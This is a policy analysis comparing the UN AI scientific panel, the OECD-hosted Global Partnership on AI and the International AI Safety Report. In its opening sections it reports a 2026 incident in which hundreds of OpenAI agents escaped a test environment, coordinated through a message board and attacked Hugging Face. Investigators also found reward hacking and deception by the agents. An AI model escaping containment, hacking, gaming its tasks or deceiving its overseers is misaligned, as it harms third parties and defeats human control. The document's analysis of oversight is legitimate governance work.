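Two weeks later, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticized the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the panel had presented a company's negligence as a technical mystery. They also objected to the panel's choice of case, framing, treatment of liability and "structural opacity".

They asked why the panel had started with this incident and why it treated agents as a new kind of risk. They saw the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent. The panel conceded much of this by putting cybersecurity first in its press release. Saxe, an outside expert, told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup. But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them then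 worked together, and that cooperation is new enough to deserve a brief. METR found that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

A better objection to the choice of case is that the panel had little choice. It cannot demand evidence, so it can only study incidents that others have already documented, and this one was documented in depth because OpenAI gave METR access. Another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health database in June, but the public learned of it from Australia's prime minister on 23 September, two days after the brief came out. A panel that works from published sources tends to learn most about the companies that disclose most, and it may mistake the incidents they disclose for typical ones.

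Tucker and colleagues wrote that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They argued that a harmful shortcut is the logical result when an agent has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it, and weakly enforced rules. This fits METR's finding about the impossible tasks fairly well and is close to the panel's own explanation of reward hacking. The two sides disagree more about who is to blame than about the mechanism.

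The critics also accused the panel of treating text that a model generates as the diary of a humanlike mind. The panel had tried to forestall this by explaining that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". So the brief does assign responsibility to the company. But the panel went beyond shorthand when it wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. METR had warned that its AI-written summaries might exaggerate how coordinated the agents were, or be too charitable about their deceptions. Without the transcripts, the panel could not tell whether a given anecdote was distorted in these ways. It would have done better to describe what the agents did without saying how willing they were.

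The incident is just as serious whether or not the agents had anything like intentions. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's record of the intrusion lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

The third complaint was that the panel looked for technical fixes when the law already offers liability, which does not depend on contested predictions of catastrophe. The brief does discuss civil liability, calling it "one established way to place some costs of unsafe activity on those responsible" and noting that insurers could encourage safer behaviour. It then lists the difficulties: proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and covering losses too large for one firm. Critics can reasonably say that liability deserved more space, but they are less convincing when they present it as sufficient.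 Courts usually base damages on the harm done, and the harm here was slight compared with what the same behaviour could do in a more capable system. In any case, the panel's mandate prevented it from recommending anything, including liability.

The critics have a stronger case when they say the panel lacks transparency. The panel labelled the text an advance unedited version and promised to keep earlier versions online. But in its press release it stressed its independence from the UN without saying who drafted the brief, why the members chose this incident or whether any of them disagreed. Publishing the working methods that Britain has asked for would take the panel very little effort.

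### Access by agreement

METR's work was much closer to an incident investigation than the panel's, but it could go only as far as OpenAI allowed. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. The list left out three other topics METR had proposed: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected.

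The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR was explicit that its review would not be a comprehensive investigation of root causes. Such an investigation would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR thought it could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. No such investigation by an outsider has been disclosed for this incident.

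OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had included over a hundred. METR nevertheless stated that, apart from the redactions noted in its report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

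A less visible limit is that outside investigators depend on developers to invite them. METR's investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims, and they had refused payment for the work. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but air-accident investigators with a legal right to examine the wreckage don't face the same pressure, because they don't need the airline's invitation.

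OpenAI limited the verbatim excerpts and removed some figures on the length of the agents' transcripts, both for intellectual property reasons.

That reason may well be sincere, which makes it harder for an international host to overcome. A company that keeps such details from its competitors is unlikely to readily share them with a body whose members include those competitors' home governments. Better confidentiality rules would help, as would a treaty or national law requiring developers to cooperate after a serious incident. The panel has neither, and expanding its secretariat would not provide them.

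### The Security Council meeting

Two days after the brief appeared, the UN Security Council held a ministerial briefing on the same risks. France, which held the presidency that month, convened the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that the subject fell within the Council's responsibility for international security because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

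Bengio spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, and was much blunter than the brief. He said the dangers were "real and imminent" and that the companies could slow down if they chose to. Stanciuc reported that Bengio also called for the licensing of frontier AI, which the panel he co-chairs could not have done. Governments that want advice on what to do can evidently get it from individual members rather than from the panel itself.

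Several speakers asked for things that an institution would have to provide. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, rapid incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier capabilities. Although OpenAI's control over the evidence had limited METR's work, Altman's requests suggest some willingness to accept common rules. OpenAI could still support common standards without agreeing to open its records to an international body.

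Clément Delangue of Hugging Face gave the Council a practical reason for cooperation. An American company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Delangue said his company used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

The United States and China, the governments with the most power over frontier developers, disagreed about what should follow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Both countries are permanent members of the Security Council, so either can veto a resolution to create an investigative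 body or oblige companies to cooperate with one.

The meeting seems to have led to little in the Council itself. When the Council returned to AI on 24 November, it discussed AI and drones in war, and Secretary-General Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). In September, the United States and China took a more concrete step on incidents with a narrow deal, which the Center on International Cooperation lists separately from the UN's own processes.

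## The Global Partnership on AI before and after it joined the OECD

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) has far fewer members than the United Nations. They are the European Union and 46 countries, most of them wealthy democracies. The United States, which voted against the members of the UN panel, helped found GPAI, while China has never belonged to it. GPAI has existed since 2020 and has run a project on AI safety, so its record gives some evidence of how a smaller group of governments handles the subject.

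### From a planned panel to a partnership

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess climate research for governments. They also saw the panel as a check on the free-market American approach to AI, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024). When they presented the plan to the G7 leaders at Biarritz in 2019, every member except the United States supported it.

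The United States joined in 2020 after all, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China. The Trump administration disliked the original name's resemblance to that of the climate panel, so the founders changed it to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). The United States also wanted the OECD to host the partnership and suggested basing it on the OECD's 2019 AI Principles. Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI in 2020.

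Some people already hoped GPAI might make a new agency unnecessary. Two years earlier, Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith had proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization to discuss policy and set standards. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) conceded that a new body was "surely not the only option" and named GPAI among the groups that could take on the role. They had regulation in mind, and nobody was yet proposing that GPAI host experiments.

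### Structure, money and mission

Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, and they largely built one. The OECD hosted the secretariat, but a Canadian centre in Montreal and the French computing institute Inria in Paris oversaw the working groups, which studied subjects such as data governance and the future of work. A third centre later opened in Tokyo. Brookings found that this structure left the other members feeling that GPAI was not theirs. Neither they nor the OECD had a clear way to contribute to the substance of its work.

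Relying on national centres also made the working groups hard to fund, because governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. Paying an international organisation is easier, but the founders were slow to realise that GPAI would need much money. To attract members, they had suggested that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. Staff came and went, and the early momentum faded. Brookings concluded that anyone founding an international body should plan on at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. A laboratory for frontier AI safety research would need far more.

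GPAI's worst problem was that participants disagreed about its purpose. Many experts joined expecting to recommend policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted that officials would make policy elsewhere, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that was useful. Meanwhile the OECD, which hosted GPAI, was outperforming it on AI. The OECD's own expert network wrote a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and the beginnings of a method for tracking incidents.

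GPAI's founders recruited members before settling who would pay and what the work was. Founders who settled both first could avoid most of GPAI's trouble, so its history supports a narrower conclusion than Brookings' view that the UN should repurpose an existing body rather than build a new one. GPAI did do well at diplomacy, growing from 15 members to 29 in four years and adding Argentina, Brazil and Senegal.

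### The merger with the OECD

In July 2024, at a summit in New Delhi, GPAI and the OECD combined their work on AI under the GPAI name. The new partnership included 44 countries and kept all three expert centres (OECD, 2024). Under the OECD's *Future of GPAI and the GPAI Secretariat* (2024), countries outside the OECD take part on an equal footing, and OECD rules govern the budget and the programme of work. The proposal was also meant to lower costs and reduce duplication.

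Two months later, Brookings predicted that the merger would fix all three weaknesses, and it was largely right about structure. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, a Council of ministers and senior outside representatives now sets the general direction. A Plenary of all members meets twice a year to approve the work programme, endorse policy outputs and decide on new members. A smaller Steering Group prepares proposals between meetings. The centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo have seats on the Council and the Steering Group, but the members decide what GPAI works on. More than 500 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society advise them.

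This suits a programme of policy studies, but frontier testing would need a standing team that could act without waiting for the next Plenary.

To join the partnership, a country must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, be able to nominate experts, and pay EUR 20,000 a year. All existing members must then agree, so any one of them could keep China out. The United States joined partly to isolate China. Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since the merger, and Senegal is still the only African member.

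GPAI's membership is poorly suited to safety research. It leaves out China, one of the two countries that build most frontier models, so GPAI could not give research the reach that people hope for from the UN. It also includes 46 governments, which is too many to trust with a detailed record of how a model broke into a well-defended network. A host inside the OECD would probably have to restrict such material to a few members, and the others would then help pay for findings they could not see.

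### What the dues would buy

Brookings expected the merger to give GPAI a dependable budget of regular dues and voluntary contributions for particular projects. The fee for new members roughly indicates the scale of funding governments have in mind.

If all 46 countries paid EUR 20,000 a year, the total would be EUR 920,000, or about $1.06 million at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. That comes to $528,000 over 220 working days. The countries' combined dues would therefore cover a year of AI use for two such researchers, with almost nothing left for salaries.

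| Possible use | Cost | What EUR 920,000 would cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI used by OpenAI's median researcher | $2,400 a working day | Two researchers for a year |
| AI used by METR to read the Hugging Face transcripts | About $400,000 | Two such investigations, with some money left |
| A dozen Zero Energy runs | About $2,000 | About 500 sets of runs |
| Minimum budget for a new body, per Brookings | $5–7 million a year | 15 to 21 per cent of one year |

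The first row depends on the exchange rate and on the assumption that OpenAI's figure describes a working day. List prices also overstate what OpenAI pays, though an outside laboratory might well have to pay them. The flat fee is a larger assumption, because the OECD asks it of countries seeking to join, while OECD members already pay the organisation under a separate scale.

GPAI's real budget is therefore probably larger than EUR 920,000, but the OECD's page about GPAI lists the fee and no total for the OECD's work on AI. A government considering the OECD as a host for safety research should first ask for that total and the share of it that donors could withdraw.

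The third row is more encouraging. Even this small sum would pay for hundreds of repetitions of a test, provided others had designed the test and obtained the model. An OECD testing programme would lack engineers and developers willing to take part long before it lacked money for computing.

### The SAFE project

GPAI's most direct work on frontier risk was the Safety and Assurance of Generative AI (SAFE) project. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 governments agreed on principles for advanced AI in 2023 and asked GPAI to run practical projects. Eighteen GPAI experts carried it out, with Inma Martinez and Cyrus Hodes as co-chairs, according to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025). The Tokyo centre considered supporting the project its core mission.

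One of SAFE's two tracks mapped ways of making artificial general intelligence safe, meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Hodes and Corruble (2025), in *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape*, described the result, an online collection of about 80 short articles. They sorted the risks into three groups:

- malicious use, such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and mass surveillance
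- harmful side effects, such as bias, unemployment and the loss of human skills
- misalignment, in which a system's behaviour departs from what people intended, for instance by deceiving them or copying itself

Articles on risks explain their causes and link to articles on possible solutions. Articles on solutions explain how they work, which tools exist and where they fall short. Methods still in development have a separate article type. Labels show the kind of harm, the kind of AI, and whether a measure applies before or after release. An official who knows nothing about the field could start with a concern about bioterrorism and find specific safeguards.

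Hodes and Corruble considered the links the main advance on earlier databases, which mostly listed risks alone. A risk with no linked solution should stand out as a gap that deserves money or attention. But a link may be missing from the collection of 80 articles either because nobody has a solution or because nobody has written the article, so a funder would still need an expert to judge which gaps are real. Hodes and Corruble acknowledged that the map was not exhaustive and that it mainly catalogued solutions without fully evaluating how well they work.

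Of the four kinds of work, this was synthesis, and fairly light. It appeared about two months after the first *International AI Safety Report*, which covered many of the same risks. The map was arguably easier to search, but only as long as somebody kept it current, and Hodes and Corruble wrote that the update schedule would depend on funding. In their summary they advertise a database of the organisations working on each safeguard, but a later chapter lists that information as a planned addition. The published text also has a bracketed placeholder where the platform's web address should be.

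The Tokyo centre, the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, funded the work. The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) led the research, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance contributed. Neither China nor the United Arab Emirates belongs to GPAI, so the membership rules evidently did not stop outside institutions from contributing to one of its projects. This is an advantage of working through experts, but helping with a literature review does not give a Chinese institute access to a Chinese company's models.

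*Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) covers the other track, which examined how AI safety institutes and developers check models. It describes methods such as simulated attacks, audits of failures and the study of a model's internal workings. It found that not every institute could handle the technical difficulty of testing large language models. It also found that engineers, regulators and policymakers mean different things by words such as "safety" and "alignment", which makes it harder for countries to make their rules compatible.

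Their text goes well beyond frontier safety to cover deepfake laws, small firms' slow adoption of AI and the threat to creative work. They thought it very possible that small models, which are cheaper and easier to check, would relieve the pressure to adopt the largest ones. A year later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on some of OpenAI's most advanced models, so small models had not removed the problem of checking large ones.

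Both SAFE reports open with a note that GPAI and OECD members did not approve them and that they do not reflect the members' positions. The stated reason is that the experts had planned the work before the merger. Not needing approval gave the experts useful freedom. Hodes and Corruble begin with estimates by researchers and company heads of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which dozens of governments might have spent months negotiating. But the lack of approval also meant that no government had endorsed the findings or committed to act on them.

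### The priorities of February 2026

Cortés and colleagues wanted the work to continue inside the merged partnership, and in September 2025 they added proposals for further research. The GPAI Council met in New Delhi the following February, with Singapore and Korea in the chair. In the co-chairs' summary, GPAI (2026) listed the key projects that ministers and heads of delegation wanted to pursue:

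- tracking national AI policies, with new live data on computing capacity and investment
- making the Hiroshima reporting framework easier to use and recruiting more participants
- analysing new developments, including AI agents
- enlarging a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI
- writing a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI
- studying AI's effects on agriculture and other sectors

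The summary does not mention SAFE. The expert centres reported on pilot projects, competitions and work with young people. Some of the listed projects could help safety researchers indirectly. For example, data on computing capacity would help show which countries can train frontier models, and the catalogue could spread testing software that national institutes have written. None of the projects involves obtaining a frontier model and experimenting on it.

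The merger gave GPAI a clearer mission, as Brookings predicted, but that mission is to supply governments with evidence and tools for policy. The OECD is good at this, and its members seem satisfied. They could choose to set up an AI research programme instead, since the OECD's nuclear agency has run laboratory research for decades. Such a programme would need its own staff and money, and ministers did not ask for one in February.

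Budget is the hardest part of the forecast to judge. SAFE relied on outside donors for its mapping work, but it began before the merger, so it is weak evidence about funding under the new arrangement.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The G7's Hiroshima process also produced a voluntary code of conduct, which lists 11 kinds of action for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire on how companies apply the code, and it publishes their answers. The questionnaire's seven themes include risk evaluation, information security, incident management and investment in safety research. This reporting is GPAI's most regular contact with frontier developers.

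Organisations filed 25 reports in 2025. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler second version, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized firms, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). By the end of September it had received 31 reports. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in Korea reported in both years, and the operator of the Paris metro first reported in 2026. No Chinese organisation appears in the OECD's list.

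The OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before it publishes them, and it forbids companies to include confidential information. The framework can therefore give researchers only information that companies are willing to make public.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some described single models while others described a whole company. Many questions asked only whether a company did something. Companies wrote about their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores, and most did not separate measures already in force from planned ones. Some developers of the largest models relied heavily on documents they had already published. In OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency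 Report* (2025), for instance, the first answer refers the reader to the company's Preparedness Framework.

Bogen and colleagues nevertheless saw value in the exercise because it made companies organise their policies and let them learn from one another. They recommended that companies say which parts of a report an outsider has audited. This would take little effort and would help safety researchers see where firmer evidence might exist.

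The second version combines tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can at least count practices. The OECD's first analysis of the answers on agents, *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Twenty of the 26 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, its memory and the networks it can reach. An assessment of the model alone could easily miss a route like the agents' message board in the Hugging Face incident.

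The number is much less informative about the companies that matter most for frontier risk. Most of the 31 build applications or use other people's models, so a low share may reflect how many small deployers took part. A ticked box also doesn't show that the assessment was good. A researcher could use the reports to decide which companies to question, or to compare OpenAI's answers from April 2025 with those it published ten weeks after admitting responsibility for the attack. The researcher would still have to test a safeguard to find out whether it works.

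The framework also overlaps heavily with European law. CeSIA found that 80 per cent of the new questions refer to requirements that the EU regime already covers, as two of its staff wrote in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. This makes taking part easier, since a company can reuse evidence it has prepared for EU regulators. But a regulator with legal powers may therefore hold a fuller version of what the OECD publishes.

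### The incident monitor

The OECD also runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which entered its first phase in 2023. It relies on a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AI then writes a summary and assigns labels for details such as the type of harm and the industry affected. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy, has supported the project.

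The OECD's entry on the Hugging Face breach, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, shows what this method can produce. Its summary describes one autonomous agent that escaped its testing environment and attacked the company from 11 to 13 July. METR later found that about 700 agents had joined in. The entry lists harm to property and reputation, and classifies the event as an incident because actual harm occurred. It links to news articles, but the summary doesn't explain how the agents communicated or why they attacked. METR needed transcripts to answer those questions.

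Early press accounts are inevitably incomplete, but the monitor is still useful as an index because it covers many countries and kinds of harm using the same definitions. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's contents into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety and privacy, and tracked each theme's share of coverage. These shares measure journalists' attention, which can rise while the underlying harm falls. They cannot give the rate at which agents misbehave, because that would require knowing how many agents were running and how many incidents went unreported.

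The OECD acknowledges in *AI Incidents* that press and academic reports probably cover only a small share of what goes wrong. The gap may be especially wide for frontier models, since much of their misbehaviour happens inside a developer's own systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of the recent cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

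Legal reporting duties have not closed the gap yet. GovAI notes that California officials judged the Hugging Face breach below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

The OECD could do more here without a laboratory. It has written a common framework for reporting incidents, and most governments that receive confidential reports, or soon will, are members. If they agreed to share those reports, a small secure team could look for patterns across companies. The UN panel found that no single company or government can do this. The team would need vetted analysts and an agreement on what members may share, and it would still depend on national authorities to require developers to provide information.

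## The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report), the most detailed international account of frontier risk, was produced outside both the UN and the OECD. It has no founding treaty, membership fee or permanent host. Britain commissioned it, and a single scientist has final say over its text. This light arrangement has produced a great deal of synthesis, but its future depends on a few people and on Britain's willingness to continue.

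### Who writes it and who decides

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 30 nations agreed to develop an independent international report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who became co-chair of the UN panel more than two years later, to lead the report, and AISI provided the secretariat. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the report in February 2024.

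Under these rules, the chair decides the scope, picks the writers and senior advisers, and has the final say on the text, including its wording. The secretariat helps recruit the writers, collects comments and keeps the work on schedule. Writers must point out where experts disagree and where the evidence is weak, and they must not recommend policies. They may cite high-quality work that has not been peer reviewed, which is sensible because results in this field are often out of date within a year.

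Each participating country nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice during the drafting of each report. Canada nominated its chief science adviser and Brazil nominated a university professor, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Members comment on drafts, and the chair tries to bring them to agreement. If they can't agree, the chair decides, and members who still disagree can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording their view.

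Governments have less influence over the report than they might have expected. In a UK government press release announcing the advisory panel, Bengio said the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nominees to the panel "provided technical feedback only".

The UN panel needs broad agreement among 40 members, while the chair of the Safety Report can settle a dispute alone. This is faster, but it makes the text depend heavily on who the chair is. The rules do not cover how to choose a chair, how long the chair serves or who could replace one. Britain asked Bengio to take the role, and he was a widely respected choice. A permanent institution would need rules on these points.

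For the 2026 edition, outside specialists read early drafts of each part. A combined draft then went to the government nominees, the senior advisers, and reviewers from civil society and industry. The 18 companies on the list of reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list includes no Chinese company, although two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers. The writers could reject any comment. The UN's climate panel publishes its reviewers' comments and the replies, but the report's rules do not require the secretariat to do this, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the companies' comments changed the report.

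The rules also contain nothing about funding, and the edition's credits give no budget. Britain provides most of the secretariat through AISI, and Mila, which Bengio founded, provides the rest. The British Crown owns the copyright but allows free reuse, so a new host could build on the existing text without negotiating for permission.

### Three publications in 21 months

| Edition | Published | Presented at | Experts | Who nominated advisers |
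|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul summit | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN |
| First full edition | January 2025 | Paris summit | About 100 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN |
| Second edition | February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Over 100 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN |

Britain had planned the first full edition for the end of 2024, but it came out about a month late. Bengio's team issued two short "Key Updates" in 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly publication. The October update covered new capabilities, and the November update covered safeguards and risk management.

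The United States is missing from the 2026 list. The newsletter equitablefutures, in *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, reported that Bengio had confirmed that the country had refused to back the new edition. China, India, Japan and the large European states nominated advisers again.

A government that backs a Safety Report nominates an adviser but does not endorse the findings, and the report includes a disclaimer saying so. The American withdrawal probably did little harm to the science, since researchers from MIT, Stanford, Harvard and Princeton were among the writers. It matters more after publication, because nominees are supposed to promote the findings at home, and the US government, which has the most power over frontier developers, no longer has a nominee.

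The writers are also a much narrower group than the advisers. The 2026 edition lists 33 writers besides the chair, nearly all at North American or European institutions, while the UN panel's members come from 37 countries. Readers in Kenya or Indonesia could reasonably ask who decided which risks mattered, even though both countries nominated advisers.

Existing organisations did help with the report. Bengio presented a draft of the first full edition to an expert group on 14 November 2024, according to the OECD (2024). For the second edition, the OECD developed four scenarios of AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, and the Forecasting Research Institute contributed forecasts. The OECD could therefore contribute substantial analysis without hosting the project or persuading its members to agree on the rest of the report.

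### How the two reports treat safeguards

The Safety Report and the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 both discuss the reliability of safeguards, the technical measures meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm. They reach similar conclusions, but the Safety Report is far more detailed.

Bengio and colleagues devote a twelve-page section to safeguards. They describe 17 kinds, with the main strength and weakness of each, and group them by whether developers apply them while building a model, while running it, or after its outputs have spread. Judging by its reference numbers, the section introduces about 175 sources, compared with 386 in the UN panel's entire report. The UN report has no section on safeguards, and its findings on them appear in passages on open models, agents, languages and governance.

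| Subject | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before, but still at a high rate | Developers have the most control over misuse here, but it is "currently insufficient" |
| Models anyone can download | Filtering the training data can resist malicious retraining ten times better than later defences | Developers have almost no ability to prevent misuse |
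| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Helps find flaws, but training a model to write harmless reasoning can teach it to mislead | Promising if the reasoning is legible and faithful to what the model does |
| Human oversight | People trust AI too much and often cannot keep up with it | Adding a reviewer does not automatically help; people should take uncertain and ethical decisions |
| Less common languages | Some chatbots cause harm more readily in languages rare in their training data | The same, and safeguards may miss local misuse such as mobile-money scams in East Africa |

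In the row on downloadable models, the UN panel correctly says that a developer can do almost nothing once a model is on other people's computers. The Safety Report adds that developers can use filtering before that point, though it warns that filtering may remove useful abilities. An official who read only the panel's shorter treatment might conclude that the choice is between banning such models and accepting the risk. In the row on languages, the panel's treatment is more useful, because its example of mobile-money fraud would help a regulator in Kenya more than another list of attacks on chatbots.

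Neither document grades its confidence on a formal scale. Bengio and colleagues instead describe how far the evidence goes for each method and close the section with a list of gaps. They write, for example, that experts disagree considerably about the promise of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and that developers have made little use of it in their products. The UN panel tends to write about safeguards more bluntly and with fewer qualifications, perhaps because it had no room for them, although its need for broad agreement might have been expected to make it cautious. It states, for example, that current oversight mechanisms cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control of agents.

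Some of the panel's references are also weak. It supports its statement that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped with a single theoretical paper from 2015, written years before today's agents existed. The statement is probably correct, but that paper doesn't explain why. The Safety Report's evidence on falling attack rates is weak too, because it comes from developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The report's evidence was all collected before December 2025, so only the panel could cover Claude Mythos Preview.

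The two reports do not independently confirm each other. The panel cites the Safety Report for its finding that assurance about frontier models depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for its account of the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act before good evidence exists or risk acting too late. At least three people worked on both reports (Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir), so the reports' agreement partly reflects the same scientists' views.

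### Merge them, divide the work or keep both

In August 2024, a year before the UN panel existed, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed two tracks in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. The UN would run a broad process involving all its members, and an independent group would write a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI. They wanted the two to coordinate but remain separate, because a single process would struggle to be rigorous, quick and politically inclusive at once. The possible hosts they considered for the independent report were the institutes' network, the OECD and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific academies and associations.

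Events have roughly followed this plan, although nobody has formally adopted it. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier, partly to complement the UN panel. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept labour markets and human autonomy, so some overlap remains. The United Nations describes its panel as complementary to other efforts and contrasts its continuing assessments with "one-off reports". That description hardly fits the International AI Safety Report, which has had three publications, although nobody is obliged to produce a fourth.

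The division became less clear in September, when the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose loss of control, a topic central to the Safety Report's remit, for its first thematic brief. In February, Bengio and colleagues had reserved the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The panel's definition is looser and does not require the loss to be permanent. In its press release, the panel quoted Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together that summer.

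Both judgements can be correct, because OpenAI did regain control of its agents. But an official who read both texts could easily think that scientists had changed their minds within seven months, when much of the difference comes from the definitions. The two secretariats could avoid this confusion without merging, by agreeing on a shared glossary, which they could do in a few weeks.

A merger would also help small ministries, which have time for one long document at most, because every UN member already receives the panel's. One office could do a single literature search for both reports, and the Safety Report would no longer depend on one government's willingness to staff it. The panel would gain a much stronger technical base than it could build from borrowed UN staff.

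Merging the Safety Report with the UN panel's report would mainly reduce the depth of coverage, since many UN members would resist giving frontier safety a much larger share of the panel's report. It would also put all the work under one mandate just before governments review that mandate in 2027. If they weakened the panel or disagreed about renewing it, there would be no separate report to continue the work. Keeping two overlapping reports reduces that risk and is fairly inexpensive, since the Safety Report's secretariat has only fourteen people.

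Independence from governments was once another reason for separation, and it could become one again. In May 2025, while states were still negotiating the panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an expert committee, working groups and a political council. The working groups would publish a report every six months and extra reports on urgent topics, releasing preliminary drafts first. Under the Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, government representatives on the council could add dissenting footnotes to the main annual report, change its wording by a two-thirds vote on each amendment, and approve the result by consensus if possible and otherwise by two-thirds.

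The Oxford design would have governments vote on findings in order to secure political support. Governments that have voted for a finding would find it harder to dismiss later, but scientists may trust it less if they suspect that a majority of officials softened it. The Assembly gave governments no such power over the UN panel's findings, so on this point the panel is closer to the Safety Report than to the Oxford design. If the 2027 review introduced government approval, the case for an independent report would be much stronger.

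Keeping the International AI Safety Report outside the UN has not secured American participation. The United States voted against the members of the UN panel, but it also stopped nominating an adviser to the report, which Britain, a close ally, had commissioned. Objections to the UN cannot explain the second decision.

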